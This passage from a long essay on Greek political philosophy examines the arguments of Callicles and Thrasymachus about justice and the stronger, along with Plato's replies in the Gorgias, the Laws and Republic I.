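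The argument has a larger gap. If the captain really was plotting, and the tyrant rules safely for thirty years after the captain's death, the tyrant seems to have got exactly what he wanted. Polus soon brings up a man like this, Archelaus, the king of Macedonia. Polus says that Archelaus got his uncle and his cousin drunk and murdered them, then drowned his seven-year-old half-brother in a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Socrates says he cannot tell whether Archelaus is happy without knowing how educated and how just he is.

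That reply assumes that injustice is bad for the unjust man himself, which the argument about wanting does not prove. Brown and Shaw acknowledge that the argument shows only how tyrants could fail to do what they want, not that they do. They fill the gap by identifying what a person wants with what would seem best to him if he made all his beliefs and desires consistent. Everyone admits on a little reflection that he wants to live well. Socrates also thinks that everyone would agree, after more reflection, that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, because everyone he has questioned has turned out to hold beliefs that imply it. On this reading, even Archelaus wants to be just without knowing it.

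The first part of this is plausible. The second is a generalisation from the people who have talked to Socrates, and Brown and Shaw allow that further cases could undermine it. Callicles himself may not fit it. He can accept that power is worthless without knowledge of what is good, since he has always wanted his superior men to be intelligent. But he would say that an intelligent tyrant knows pleasure to be the good and gets plenty of it. Socrates therefore needs his later arguments about pleasure if his refutation is to apply to a tyrant who makes no mistakes about his own safety.

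### Safety at a tyrant's side

Callicles warned Socrates earlier in the dialogue that a philosopher cannot protect himself. After Callicles has begun to answer only to please Gorgias, Socrates returns to this warning and asks how a man can avoid suffering wrong. Socrates answers that a man must either rule the city, perhaps as a tyrant, or be a friend of whoever rules it. Callicles is delighted and, for once, praises him.

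Socrates then argues that a savage and uneducated tyrant could be friends only with a man of the same character, who praises and blames the same things and is willing to submit to him. The tyrant would fear anyone much better than himself and despise anyone much worse. So a young man who wants to be safe in such a city must train himself from childhood to share the tyrant's likes and dislikes. If he succeeds, nobody will wrong him with impunity. But he will also be able to do as much wrong as he likes without being punished, and he will have ruined his soul by imitating his master.

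Callicles objects that the tyrant's friend can kill anyone who refuses to imitate the tyrant. Socrates replies that he knows this, but that a bad man will be killing a good one. Callicles asks whether that isn't what makes people angry, and Socrates answers that the purpose of life is not to stay alive as long as possible. He gives the example of a ship's pilot, who brings people safely from Aegina for two obols, and whole families with their belongings from Egypt for a couple of drachmas, and then walks quietly up and down beside his ship. Socrates says the pilot does not boast because he cannot tell which of his passengers he has benefited by not letting them drown. If saving lives were so great, Callicles would have no reason to look down on pilots and engineers.

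Socrates then applies the argument to Callicles' own career. Power in Athens depends on the favour of the people, and to win it Callicles must really become like them, not just pretend. This should hurt Callicles, who despises the majority and hates the thought of serving anyone. He answers that Socrates somehow seems to be right, but adds, "I do not quite believe you." Socrates blames this doubt on the love of the people in Callicles' soul. Blackson (2023) notes in *Believing for Practical Reasons in Plato's Gorgias* that Socrates also tells Callicles he will be persuaded if they examine the same matters often and in a better way.

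This is a convincing warning to ambitious men who depend on others. A courtier who has to laugh at his master's cruelties every day may well come to enjoy them. Socrates' claim that pretence could never work is less convincing, and he gives little reason for it. A patient hypocrite of the kind Antiphon's argument encourages might flatter a tyrant for years while keeping his own opinions. He would still have to take part in the tyrant's crimes, but whether that is the greatest of evils for him depends on whether Socrates' earlier claims about injustice are true.

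Socrates also mentions two ways to be safe, ruling and imitating the ruler, but discusses only the second. A man who rules does not have to imitate a master. Most tyrants need soldiers and allies and have to please them to some extent, so part of the argument applies to them too. But it would not apply to a man strong enough to rule without anyone's help.

### What Callicles could still say

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides Callicles' position into his criticism of conventional justice, his account of natural justice, his account of virtue and his hedonism. It concludes that Socrates' arguments count against only the last two, and leaves open whether someone could restate the first two without them. Apart from his remark about the order of the cosmos, Socrates' replies concern virtue and pleasure, and they do not refute Callicles' claim that the many invented the rule of equal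 shares to protect themselves.

A hedonist could revise Callicles' position by giving up the admiration for the brave man. He would say that the good is pleasure over a whole life, and that a sensible person weighs present pleasures against later pains, as Jeremy Bentham proposed in the eighteenth century. Courage and intelligence would matter only when they help a person achieve this good. The coward's pleasure on the battlefield would then be no objection, and the leaking jars would only warn against appetites that bring more pain than pleasure. On this view, a strong man has good reason to be unjust if injustice brings him more pleasure than pain.

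This version survives Socrates' argument about cowards, but it no longer supports natural justice. If pleasure is all that matters, a weak man's pleasure is as good as a strong man's, and nothing makes it just for the strong man to have more. Only the prudential claim remains, and Antiphon had made that without any theory of superior men. This hedonist also need not want what Callicles wants. Epicurus, the best-known ancient hedonist, recommended simple tastes because they are easy to satisfy.

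A follower of Nietzsche would instead drop the claim that pleasure is the good. They would say that the rare person who can do great things is worth more than a thousand contented people, and that the morality of equal shares wrongs him by holding him to their level. He should have more because he can make something of it, whether or not he enjoys himself. Socrates' examples of the jars and the happy coward don't count against this view, and it is closer than hedonism to the admiration for exceptional men in Callicles' speeches.

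A defender of Callicles' view must still say what makes the superior man superior. If it is his ability to achieve something, such as founding a city or writing a tragedy, then his share should depend on what the work requires, and he has no more claim to the rest than the doctor in Socrates' example had to extra food. The people who give things up for the work can also reasonably ask whether it is worth the sacrifice. If he is superior only in his ability to dominate others, then the many are superior whenever they dominate him, and Socrates' first argument applies again.

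The Nietzschean might answer that greatness, like beauty, needs no purpose. That may be true, but it explains only why people might admire a great man. Admiring him does not oblige them to give him anything, and Callicles needs a reason why the people with less would do wrong to keep what they have.

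## Plato on what nature shows: cosmic order in the Gorgias and the Laws

Socrates' questions about pleasure and courage did not address Callicles' argument from nature. Plato answers it directly in a few lines of the *Gorgias*, and at far greater length in the *Laws*, which he wrote in old age. In both dialogues he agrees that nature can show people what is just, but he thinks Callicles has misread it.

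### Why Callicles should study geometry

By this stage of the *Gorgias*, Callicles has almost stopped answering, so Socrates carries on the argument mostly by himself. He has just concluded that a temperate man is also just, pious and brave, and therefore happy. He says that a man who never restrains his desires lives like a robber and cannot be a friend to any human being or god, because he cannot share anything with them.

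Socrates then says that, according to wise men, partnership, friendship, orderliness, temperance and justice hold together heaven and earth, gods and men. That is why they call the universe *kosmos*, which means "order". He tells Callicles that, because he neglects geometry, he has not noticed the great power of "geometrical equality" among gods and men, and so he thinks people should practise *pleonexia*.

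Socrates does not explain the term "geometrical equality." It means that everyone receives a share in proportion to merit, whereas arithmetical equality gives everyone the same amount. Suppose that two merchants put 2 and 3 minas of silver into a voyage that brings back 10. Arithmetical equality gives them 5 each. Geometrical equality gives them 4 and 6, so each man doubles his money. The merchant with 6 minas has more than his partner but not more than his share. It would be *pleonexia* for him to take 7 or for his partner to insist on 5.

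Callicles considers only two arrangements, the equal shares that the many want and a superior man taking whatever he can. Geometrical equality is a third, which allows unequal shares but limits them. Plato needs it because he does not believe in equal shares either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he even holds in the *Republic* that it is natural and just for the few who should rule to have greater happiness and pleasures than the many.

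However, a ratio does not determine what counts as merit. Callicles could measure merit by courage and political intelligence, and so claim a larger share for superior men. He would have to give up his demand that their appetites grow as large as possible, since a proportionate share is limited, but he could still say that nature entitles them to more than others. Socrates also does not argue for his description of the universe, which he takes from unnamed wise men. He says that "reasons of steel and adamant" support his view that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, but then adds that he does not know how the matter stands.

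### The judgment of Zeus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Laws* (2026) describes the *Laws* as Plato's longest dialogue and one of his last. An unnamed visitor from Athens, who speaks for Plato, walks across Crete with the Cretan Clinias and the Spartan Megillus. They discuss what laws are for and then draw up laws for Magnesia, a new Cretan colony.

In the *Laws*, when discussing how to choose officials, the Visitor distinguishes two kinds of equality that share a name but are almost opposites. The first is the rule of "measure, weight, and number", in Benjamin Jowett's translation, and any lawgiver can easily apply it. The second gives more to the greater and less to the inferior, and distributes honours in proportion to virtue and education. The Visitor calls the second the judgment of Zeus and says it is justice. But ordinary people would resent a city that used nothing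 else, so he also allows the lot, as seldom as possible. For the council, the citizens elect 180 candidates from each of four property classes, and a lottery then halves the number.

Merit is no easier to define here than in the *Gorgias*. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that elsewhere in the *Laws* wealth, and even size and good looks, count when honours are distributed. Yet the Visitor also says that office should go to the man who best obeys the laws, not to anyone for his wealth, strength, size or birth. Plato may have had different honours in mind in the two passages, but he evidently found Zeus' judgment hard to apply.

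### Seven claims to rule

In the third book of the *Laws*, the Visitor lists seven claims to rule that people generally accept: those of parents over children, the noble over the ignoble, the old over the young, masters over slaves, the stronger over the weaker, the wise over the ignorant, and the winners of a lottery over the losers. Clinias remarks that people have no choice about obeying the stronger. In R. G. Bury's 1926 translation, the Visitor replies that the rule of the stronger is very common among all kinds of creatures and accords with nature, as Pindar said. Callicles read Pindar in the same way. But the Visitor considers the claim of the wise the most important, and he says, addressing Pindar, that their rule is natural too, because it is the rule of law over willing subjects, without force.

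Plato thus concedes to Callicles that the strong commonly rule the weak, and even that this is natural. But if it is equally natural for the wise to rule, then nature does not settle who should rule when a strong fool and a weak wise man both claim power. The Visitor says that the seven claims to rule conflict, and that this causes civil strife which a lawgiver has to cure.

The Visitor uses history to show why strength should not win. The early kings of Argos and Messene had sworn to keep the laws, but they tried to get more than the laws allowed and ruined themselves and Greece. They did not understand Hesiod's saying that the half is often greater than the whole. The Visitor compares too much power in a soul to too much sail on a ship or too much food in a body. He thinks any young man who holds supreme power and answers to nobody will become foolish, make his closest friends hate him,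 and lose his power. Sparta survived because it had two kings instead of one, and later checked their power with a council of twenty-eight elders and then with officials called ephors.

These examples give a city good reason to limit anyone's power, including that of a ruler it considers wise. They do not show that kings never prosper by taking more than their share. A king who loses his throne through greed was imprudent, but his imprudence alone does not show that he had no right to what he took.

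### Laws that serve only the rulers

In the fourth book, the Visitor returns to the claim of the stronger. He has just defined law as the ordering of a city by reason, the immortal element in human beings. He says some people think instead that laws should keep the established government in power, whatever it is. They define justice as what benefits the stronger, as Thrasymachus does in the *Republic*.

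The Visitor accepts this as a description of many cities. The winners of a struggle for office share no power with the losers or their descendants, and guard constantly against revenge. He says this has happened thousands of times. But he denies that such cities have real constitutions or true laws, since a true law serves the interest of the whole city, and he calls the justice that the winners claim for their laws "an empty name".

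When a ruling party calls its orders just, it wants the losers to think that they ought to obey, and not merely that they had better. The losers have no reason to think so if the orders offer them nothing. The party therefore can't dismiss the Visitor's refusal to call such orders laws by saying that it cares only about being obeyed. This refusal counts against the normative claim but not against the debunking claim, which Plato almost accepts for most existing cities.

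The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a practical disadvantage of ruling in this way, which the Visitor mentions in the eighth book. Rulers who depend on force do not want their subjects to become good soldiers, so they leave them untrained, which makes the city weaker in war.

### Justice in a mindless universe

In the tenth book of the Laws, the Visitor drafts a law against impiety and first tries to persuade the people who might break it. Clinias supposes that atheists simply cannot control their desires. The Visitor answers that they have a theory, which many people consider the height of wisdom. Plato sets it out roughly as follows.

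1. Fire, water, earth and air exist by nature and chance. They have no soul, and no mind or god directs them.
2. Their chance combinations, hot with cold and dry with moist, produced the heavens, the seasons, the plants and the animals.
3. Art came later, from mortal creatures, and much of what it produces is trivial. Medicine and farming are serious arts because they work together with nature, but lawmaking is wholly artificial.
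4. So the gods exist only by conventions that vary from place to place, and nothing is just by nature. People constantly argue about justice and change it, and whatever they decide is valid until they change it again.
5. So the height of justice is to succeed by force, and the right life according to nature is to be master of other people, not their slave under the law.

Bury's notes identify the physics as that of the atomists Leucippus and Democritus.

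The last step does not follow, because if nothing is just by nature, then success by force is not just by nature either. A mindless universe gives no grounds for either permitting or forbidding conquest. The Visitor has combined the view that justice is only a convention with Callicles' incompatible view that nature has a justice of its own. A consistent materialist could make only the prudential claim that power is pleasant and that no god will punish him for seizing it.

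The Visitor later admits that atheism need not make people unjust. Some atheists, he says, have a naturally just character. In Plato's words they "hate the evil", and they cannot be led into wrongdoing. (He would still lock them up for at least five years.)

### Soul before body

The Visitor attacks the first step, though he could have attacked the last, and argues that mind is older than fire or earth. Plato has him go through ten kinds of motion, but the proof needs only two: the motion of a thing that can move others but not itself, and that of a thing that can move both itself and others.

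1. If each thing moves only because something else moves it, nothing in the series can be the first cause of motion.
2. So the first cause must move itself. If everything stood still, only something of this kind could start moving.
3. A thing that moves itself is alive, and what makes things alive is soul. So soul is the motion that can move itself.
4. So soul is older than body, and what belongs to soul, such as thought, wishes, memory, art and law, is older than hardness, weight or physical strength.
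5. By "nature" the materialists mean whatever came first. So soul is natural in the fullest sense, and law and art, as products of mind, are at least as natural as fire.

The Visitor says that this holds if someone can prove soul to be older than body, "but not otherwise".

But soul alone does not guarantee order. Its motions include hate, fear and false opinion as well as forethought, so greed is as old as law. The Visitor therefore assumes that there are at least two souls, one that does good and one capable of the opposite. He looks at the sky to decide which of them governs the universe. He says that reason resembles a sphere turning on its own axis, because both move uniformly, in one place and by one rule. The heavens turn in this way, so he concludes that the best kind of soul must drive them and that the souls that move the sun, moon and stars are gods. He then challenges the atheist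 either to disprove that soul came first or to worship the gods for the rest of his life.

A modern reader can answer that challenge. The series of causes might have no beginning, and then it would need no first cause. Since the seventeenth century, physicists have held that a moving body keeps moving unless something acts on it, and they explain the paths of the planets by gravity. A radioactive atom breaks up without anything pushing it, yet no one thinks it is alive. The comparison between reason and rotation was weak even in Plato's time, since a millstone also turns steadily in one place.

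### Gods strong enough to take anything

The envoys at Melos believed that the gods, like men, rule wherever they have the power, and concluded that the gods would have no quarrel with Athens. Plato's gods also rule everything, and no one can resist them, but they rule as guardians. The Visitor compares them to pilots, generals, doctors, farmers and herdsmen. He says that people who expect to buy the gods off with sacrifices think of them as sheepdogs that let wolves at the flock in return for a little of the meat. He also says that taking too much is a single fault, which people call disease in bodies, pestilence in the seasons and injustice in cities.

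If Plato is right, rulers need not take from their subjects, and the Athenian envoys' conclusion fails even though the gods are all-powerful. Gods who rule for the good of their subjects would have seriously objected to the Athenians' conduct. Plato also gives reasons for his view of the gods, while the envoys offered theirs only as a belief.

The Melians could still ask why these guardians let Athens kill them. The Visitor acknowledges that people lose faith when they see wicked men rise to thrones, grow old, and leave their grandchildren in high office. He replies that each soul, in this life and after death, moves to the company it deserves, worse souls joining worse and better souls joining better, and there does and suffers whatever suits souls of its kind. Like the harm that Antiphon said nature inflicts, this penalty comes whether or not anyone is watching, but for Plato it falls on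 the unjust. Someone who watches only this life, however, will often see no such penalty. The Visitor's proof that the gods care about human affairs also depends on his earlier proof that good souls govern the heavens.

### Nature without the cosmology

Without those souls, Plato's evidence looks as selective as Callicles', since Socrates picks out the order of the heavens much as Callicles picks out the mastery of predators and kings. On a coral reef, a grouper lets a small fish called the cleaner wrasse swim into its mouth, eat its parasites and leave unharmed, yet it eats other fish of that size. Both kinds of behaviour are natural, so deciding which of them human beings should copy requires a standard that observing nature does not provide.

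This objection applies to both men, but it damages Callicles more. He appeals to nature to reject the laws of Athens, and without that appeal he has only his admiration for superior men. Someone who objects to robbery because of what it does to the victim does not need to appeal to cosmic order. Plato came close to the objection when he admitted that the rule of the stronger and the rule of the wise are both natural, and asked a lawgiver to settle the conflict between them.

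Law can also be natural even if it came later than fire. The Visitor accepted too readily that whatever came later is less natural. On the materialists' own account, lions came later than fire and water, yet nobody considers lions artificial. The anonymous author had already traced the need for law to human nature without making claims about the heavens. Being a product of mind would not give law special authority, since a robber's plan is also a product of mind.

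The comparison of *pleonexia* with disease does not depend on cosmology either. A tumour takes more than its share of what the body supplies, and when it kills the body it dies too. A greedy man may do his city as much harm, but he can outlive it or leave with what he has taken. The comparison therefore gives his fellow citizens a reason to stop him, but it gives him a reason to restrain himself only if injustice also damages his own soul, as Plato tries to show in the *Republic*.

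## Thrasymachus: justice as the advantage of the stronger, and Socrates' first answers

Socrates' argument with Thrasymachus takes up the second half of the first book of the *Republic*. Socrates has gone down to the Piraeus, the port of Athens, for a festival, and is sitting with friends in Polemarchus' house. He has just persuaded Polemarchus that it is never just to harm anyone, not even an enemy. Thrasymachus, who has been trying to interrupt, now springs at them like a wild beast. He complains that Socrates asks questions and never answers any, and demands that Socrates say what justice is. He will not accept "the beneficial", "the profitable" or "the advantageous" as an answer.

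Thrasymachus answers that justice is the advantage of the stronger, and Socrates points out that "advantage" is one of the words he banned. Roberts (2024), in *Thrasymachus, the Sight-lover*, suggests that he banned them because he thinks nothing is simply good, only good for someone, so a definition that does not say who benefits is ambiguous. Thrasymachus describes who benefits from justice in three different ways.

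### Three formulas

In Paul Shorey's translation of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus says that "the just is nothing else than the advantage of the stronger". Socrates pretends to misunderstand. He asks whether beef is also good for us, and just, because it is good for Polydamas, a champion fighter who is stronger than we are. Thrasymachus calls him a buffoon and explains that tyrants govern some cities, the people govern others, and aristocrats govern others. In each city the government is the strong party. It makes laws to suit itself, declares that obeying them is just, and punishes anyone who breaks them as a wrongdoer. He concludes that justice is the same thing everywhere, the advantage of the established government.

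Thrasymachus gives the last formula some pages later, in an angry speech where he says that justice is really "the other fellow's good". He argues that when a just man and an unjust man end a business partnership, the unjust man leaves with more, and that when they owe tax on equal estates, the just man pays more. If a just man holds public office, he neglects his own affairs, takes nothing from the treasury, and annoys his friends by refusing to bend the rules for them. His clearest example is tyranny. People punish a man who robs one temple or kidnaps one person, and call him a temple-robber or a kidnapper. But if he takes everything the citizens own and enslaves them too, they call him happy and blessed.

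As definitions, these formulas conflict. Suppose a tyrant seizes his subjects' farms and keeps the rents. He is the ruler and the stronger party, and the seizure is to his advantage, so it is just if justice is the advantage of the stronger or of the established government. But it benefits nobody except the tyrant, so it is not just if justice is another person's good. Thrasymachus himself calls tyranny the most complete form of injustice. If a ruler instead cancels a tax because his people are hungry, he serves the good of others, but none of them is stronger than he is, so his act is just only if justice is another person's good.

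### What Thrasymachus means

Many scholars treat one formula as the real definition and explain the others away, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them by their choice. Wilamowitz, Zeller and Leo Strauss start from "the advantage of the stronger" and think Thrasymachus believes in a natural right of the strong, as Callicles does. Grote and Hourani start from his agreement that it is just to obey the rulers, and think he is a conventionalist, who holds that justice is whatever the local laws require. Kerferd and Nicholson start from "another's good" and think he is an egoist, who holds that justice conflicts with a person's own interest. A. E. Taylor and Burnet call him a nihilist, who thinks there is no such thing as justice. Others, including Cross and Woozley, conclude that he is confused.

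None of these readings fits everything Thrasymachus says. He never appeals to nature, and a believer in the natural right of the strong would hardly call a successful tyrant unjust. If the tyrant's own laws allowed the seizure, a conventionalist would have to call him just. A nihilist could not consistently complain that just men pay too much tax, because he believes there are no just men. The egoist reading fits the angry speech well but does not explain why Thrasymachus began with governments and their laws.

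Long, in *Thrasymachus and the Relational Conception of Authority*, argues that Thrasymachus is consistent, because by "the stronger" he means whoever is stronger than the person acting. Long compares this to filial piety, which is reverence for one's own parents. Revering Zeus is filial piety when his daughter Athena does it, but not when Zeus does it himself. Similarly, a subject acts justly by serving his ruler, but the ruler could act justly only by serving someone who ruled over him. On this reading, a tyrant who serves himself is unjust.

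This solves the problem of the tyrant. But Thrasymachus also speaks of just men in office, who serve people weaker than themselves. Long can reply that a ruler who puts his subjects' interests first has in effect made them his rulers. That keeps the theory consistent, but "stronger" then means little more than "whoever gets the benefit", whereas Thrasymachus had explained the word by pointing to governments.

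Wedgwood (2017), in *The Coherence of Thrasymachus*, also defends Thrasymachus' consistency, though he finds it horrifying. He thinks Plato uses Thrasymachus to personify some of the worst dangers in human nature, much as Hobbes used the war of all against all. On his account, Thrasymachus has the lawless desires that Plato later attributes to tyrants, and his beliefs reflect those desires with a "hideously coherent logic".

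The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution has won general agreement, and suggests that the formulas are slogans rather than definitions. On this debunking reading, Thrasymachus means by "justice" what Hesiod meant, keeping the law and not taking more than one's share, and he is claiming that such conduct usually benefits other people at the just man's expense. Rulers encourage it because they benefit most, and just people are dupes. The encyclopedia connects this reading with Anderson's work (2016, 2024) on genealogy, criticism that explains where talk of justice comes from in order to weaken its hold. The phrase "nothing else than" also fits this reading. McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, compares it to the remark that love is nothing but biochemistry, which isn't meant to explain the word "love".

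The main evidence against the debunking reading is that Thrasymachus seems to know what a definition is. Shorey observes in his notes to the *Republic* (1930) that Thrasymachus offers a single principle for all cities, whereas several other characters in Plato give a list of examples when Socrates asks for a definition. Thrasymachus may well have meant his first formula as a definition. Even so, the debunking reading requires the least rewriting of what he says, since it lets him call the tyrant unjust in the ordinary sense.

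If this is right, Thrasymachus makes the debunking claim and the prudential claim. He is what Anderson calls a Moral Cynic, someone who thinks a life of calculated injustice is more profitable than a just one. But he does not plainly say that might makes right. When Socrates asks whether justice is a vice, Thrasymachus calls it a "most noble simplicity", and he calls injustice good judgement. When Socrates presses him, he agrees to class injustice with virtue and wisdom. By virtue he seems to mean what Homer's heroes meant, the qualities that make a man succeed. Someone can think injustice helps a man succeed without thinking it right. He soon adds that the best city will enslave other cities, and will do so unjustly. Callicles would have called the same conquest just by nature. Thrasymachus does not need a second kind of justice that favours the strong, because he thinks they prosper by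 being unjust.

### The ruler who never makes a mistake

Before Thrasymachus gives his long speech about tyranny, Socrates tries to show that his first claims contradict one another.

1. It is just to do what is to the rulers' advantage, and unjust to do the opposite.
2. It is just to obey the rulers.
3. Rulers sometimes make mistakes, and order what is to their own disadvantage.
4. So it is sometimes both just and unjust to obey them.

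Suppose a tyrant bans foreign merchants because he thinks they are spies, and the ban ruins the harbour that provides most of his income. If his subjects obey him, they act justly but also against his interest.

Cleitophon, another guest, offers Thrasymachus a way out by suggesting he meant that justice is whatever the stronger believe to be to their advantage. This is in effect the conventionalist position, and Socrates is willing to let him adopt it. Thrasymachus rejects it. He withdraws his admission that rulers make mistakes, and says that strictly speaking they never do. He argues that we speak loosely when we say that a doctor or an accountant has made a mistake, because a man makes a mistake when his knowledge fails him, and at that moment he is not practising his craft. Ruling is a craft too, so a ruler in the strict sense always orders what is best for himself.

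Most commentators have considered this a desperate evasion. Nawar defends it in *Thrasymachus' Unerring Skill and the Arguments of Republic 1* (2018). Some Greeks thought a craft was a complete body of knowledge whose success owed nothing to luck, and on that view anyone who has the craft succeeds whenever he tries. Nawar gives the example of a skilled archer who drops her arrow because someone knocks her arm. Thrasymachus would have to say that she lacked the ability to shoot at that moment.

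Nawar shows that the idea had serious defenders, but not that it is true. McAleer replies that expertise usually allows for some failure. By Thrasymachus' standard, he says, the only genuine pitchers in major league history would be the twenty-three men who had thrown a perfect game. Crafts also differ in how much failure they allow. A batter who gets a hit a third of the time is excellent, but a surgeon who successfully sets a third of the bones he treats is not.

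Thrasymachus' answer also undermines his original claim, which was about every existing city. Rulers of existing cities make mistakes, so if only an infallible ruler counts as the stronger, the claim no longer describes the laws of Athens or anywhere else. Callicles made a similar retreat when he redefined the superior as the wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the expert ruler, whom Thrasymachus introduces in the *Republic*, later becomes the centre of Plato's own political theory.

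### Doctors, pilots and shepherds

Socrates now gives five arguments, which critics have judged harshly. Julia Annas, a leading scholar of Plato, calls them "weak and unconvincing to an amazing degree". Nawar quotes her and argues that they are better than that.

Socrates begins with the doctor in the strict sense, who is a healer of the sick, not a moneymaker. Many readers think he simply generalises from doctors, pilots and horsemen to every craft. Nawar finds a stronger argument that uses Thrasymachus' own claim that crafts are perfect.

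1. Every craft provides some advantage, either to itself or to its object, the thing it works on.
2. Every craft is perfect.
3. What is perfect needs nothing, so a craft provides no advantage to itself.
4. So every craft provides an advantage to its object.
5. Ruling is a craft, and its object is the people ruled.
6. So a ruler in the strict sense seeks the advantage of his subjects.

Thrasymachus asks whether Socrates has a nurse, and says she ought to wipe his nose and teach him about sheep and shepherds. He argues that shepherds fatten their flocks for their masters' good and their own, and that rulers think of their subjects in the same way.

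This objection is rude but good. As Nawar explains, Greek shepherds often looked after other people's animals for pay, so a craft can benefit a third party, such as the owner of the flock. The first premise leaves this out. Medicine itself may be perfect and need nothing, but a doctor has needs and can use his medicine to meet them. It is also hard to say what good a shoemaker does to leather. Socrates had used a contrary argument against Polemarchus a few minutes earlier, when he said that the man best at guarding against a disease is also best at secretly passing it on. If so, a craft enables a man to help or harm its object, and does not determine which he will choose.

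Socrates answers that a shepherd in the strict sense looks only to the good of the sheep. If he thinks about eating them he is acting as a diner, and if he thinks about selling them he is acting as a businessman. Thrasymachus had insisted on speaking strictly about rulers, so he cannot fairly object when Socrates does the same with shepherds, and Shorey considers the reply fair. But the sheep are still eaten, and Thrasymachus could say that the men he admires are shepherds and diners at once, and that nothing in the craft of tending sheep stops anyone from eating them.

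### Why rulers want wages

Socrates next argues that nobody is willing to hold office without pay, which suggests that ruling does not benefit the ruler. Each craft has its own benefit: medicine produces health, and the pilot's craft produces safety at sea. If a pilot's health improves because the sea air suits him, no one calls his craft medicine. Similarly, a doctor's fee comes from a separate craft of earning wages, which he practises alongside medicine. So ruling as such benefits only the ruled, and cities have to offer rulers money or honour, or threaten them with a penalty for refusing. For good men the penalty is being ruled by someone worse. Socrates imagines a city of good men who compete to stay out of office as eagerly as people now compete to get in.

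When Socrates asks whether true rulers hold office willingly, Thrasymachus replies that he does not merely think so but knows it, and the history of Greek tyranny supports him. Socrates' argument also contradicts his earlier claim that every craft serves only its object, since, as McAleer points out, the craft of earning wages benefits the person who practises it. And if a man can practise two crafts at once, a tyrant can combine ruling with a very profitable form of wage-earning. Socrates has separated the work of governing from its profits, as he did with the doctor and the rations in the *Gorgias*, but Thrasymachus had not said that the tyrant earns what he takes.

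Socrates then says that he does not accept that justice is the advantage of the stronger, but will leave that question for another occasion, because the claim that an unjust man lives better than a just one is far more important. Ackah stresses that Socrates treats the two claims separately. The rest of the first book is about the second claim.

### Tuning a lyre

Thrasymachus has classed injustice with wisdom, and Socrates tries to show that injustice is more like ignorance. His argument depends on the verb *pleonektein*, which is related to *pleonexia* and can mean to get more than someone, to outdo him or to go beyond a limit.

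1. A just man tries to outdo unjust men but not other just men. An unjust man tries to outdo everybody.
2. An expert tries to outdo the ignorant but not other experts. An ignorant man tries to outdo everybody.
3. So the just man is like the expert, and the unjust man is like the ignorant one.
4. People are of the same kind as those they are like.
5. Experts are wise and good at what they do.
6. So the just man is wise and good, and the unjust man is ignorant and bad.

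To support the second step, Socrates points out that a musician tuning a lyre does not want to tighten the strings more than another musician would, because both aim at the same pitch. Thrasymachus agrees to all this with great reluctance, sweating in the summer heat, and Socrates says he then saw Thrasymachus blush for the first time.

The argument that makes Thrasymachus blush is weaker than he thought. An unjust man who wants more silver than his neighbour and a bad musician who overtightens a string seem to share a fault only because the Greek verb is broad enough to cover both. People who are alike in one respect also need not be alike in others, just as a burglar and a sleeping child are both quiet at night. *Philosophy at the Gymnasium* challenges the assumption that justice resembles tuning, where there is a right pitch between sharp and flat. In many skills, experts do try to beat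 one another, as generals, wrestlers and the orators whom Thrasymachus trains all do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a more valuable point in the comparison with musicians and doctors, which challenges Thrasymachus' assumption that whatever one person gains another must lose. Tuning one lyre does not put another out of tune, and a patient who recovers does not make anyone else ill. If the best things in life are like health and music, a sensible person has less reason to want more than his share. But Thrasymachus thinks the best things are wealth and power, and only one person can hold a city's throne. Socrates has not argued that Thrasymachus is wrong about which things are best.

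### The gang of thieves

Socrates next takes up Thrasymachus' earlier claim that injustice on a large enough scale is stronger, freer and more masterly than justice. He asks whether a city that has enslaved other cities and holds them down can keep this power without any justice at all.

1. A city, an army, a gang of thieves or any other group with a common unjust purpose can achieve nothing if its members wrong one another.
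2. This is because injustice produces hatred and conflict, while justice produces friendship and a common purpose.
3. So completely unjust people cannot act together.
4. So whenever unjust people have achieved something together, there was some justice among them, and they were only half corrupt.

The first step is very plausible. Suppose five thieves rob a warehouse, with one of them keeping watch in the street. If he expects the others to cheat him, he may go home or betray them to the owner. If they expect him to do so, they will not go in. A thief who trusts nobody has to work alone, and there are few warehouses he can empty alone. Thrasymachus' tyrant also needs people he can trust, because he cannot enslave a city by himself. The anonymous author had praised trust because it keeps money circulating in a law-abiding city, and Socrates adds that criminals need it too.

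So joint power depends on restraint among the people who share it. This weakens Thrasymachus' claim that justice is another's good. When the thieves divide the silver as they agreed, each gives up a chance to cheat, but each is better off than he would be in a gang where everyone cheats. Justice among them benefits the people who practise it, which Thrasymachus had said it never does.

Long thinks Thrasymachus made a fatal concession here, and that Plato worded the passage to lure him into it. Socrates first asks only whether the thieves would do better if they did not wrong one another, but then begins to speak of justice among them, and Thrasymachus does not object. He could have said that cooperation for mutual profit is neither just nor unjust, because nobody sacrifices his own interests to anyone else's. Long doubts this would have helped him much. Thrasymachus calls it justice when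 subjects refrain from stealing from their rulers or deceiving them, so it would be strange to refuse the name when rulers treat one another the same way.

The argument does not show, however, that the gang must be just to its victims. The thieves' fairness to one another leaves the owner of the warehouse worse off, because a quarrelsome gang might have failed to steal his silver. Weiss makes this point in *Socrates and Thrasymachus on Perfect and Imperfect Injustice*. A group is unjust because of what it does to outsiders, even if its members live in harmony. Justice among the members only makes the group more effective at injustice, as it could have done for the Athenians who besieged Melos.

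A gang that understood Socrates' argument would therefore treat its own members justly and outsiders unjustly, following Polemarchus' old rule of helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates calls such people half corrupt, but on this argument they have no reason to become fully just. Wronging each other as well would weaken the gang, and treating everyone justly would mean giving up crime.

Weiss adds that Thrasymachus never denied the value of cooperation and had no need to. By "perfect" injustice he meant injustice on the grandest scale, such as stealing a whole city rather than a purse. Socrates takes it to mean injustice towards everyone, including one's own partners, and then shows that it defeats itself. Weiss is right that Socrates changes the meaning of the phrase. But Thrasymachus had also agreed, during the argument about outdoing, that the unjust man tries to get the better of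 other unjust men as well as just ones. A man like that would cheat his own guards, so Socrates' argument is a fair reply to what Thrasymachus said. Thrasymachus needed to claim only that the tyrant gains by robbing those who cannot hurt him, however, and the argument is not a fair reply to that claim.

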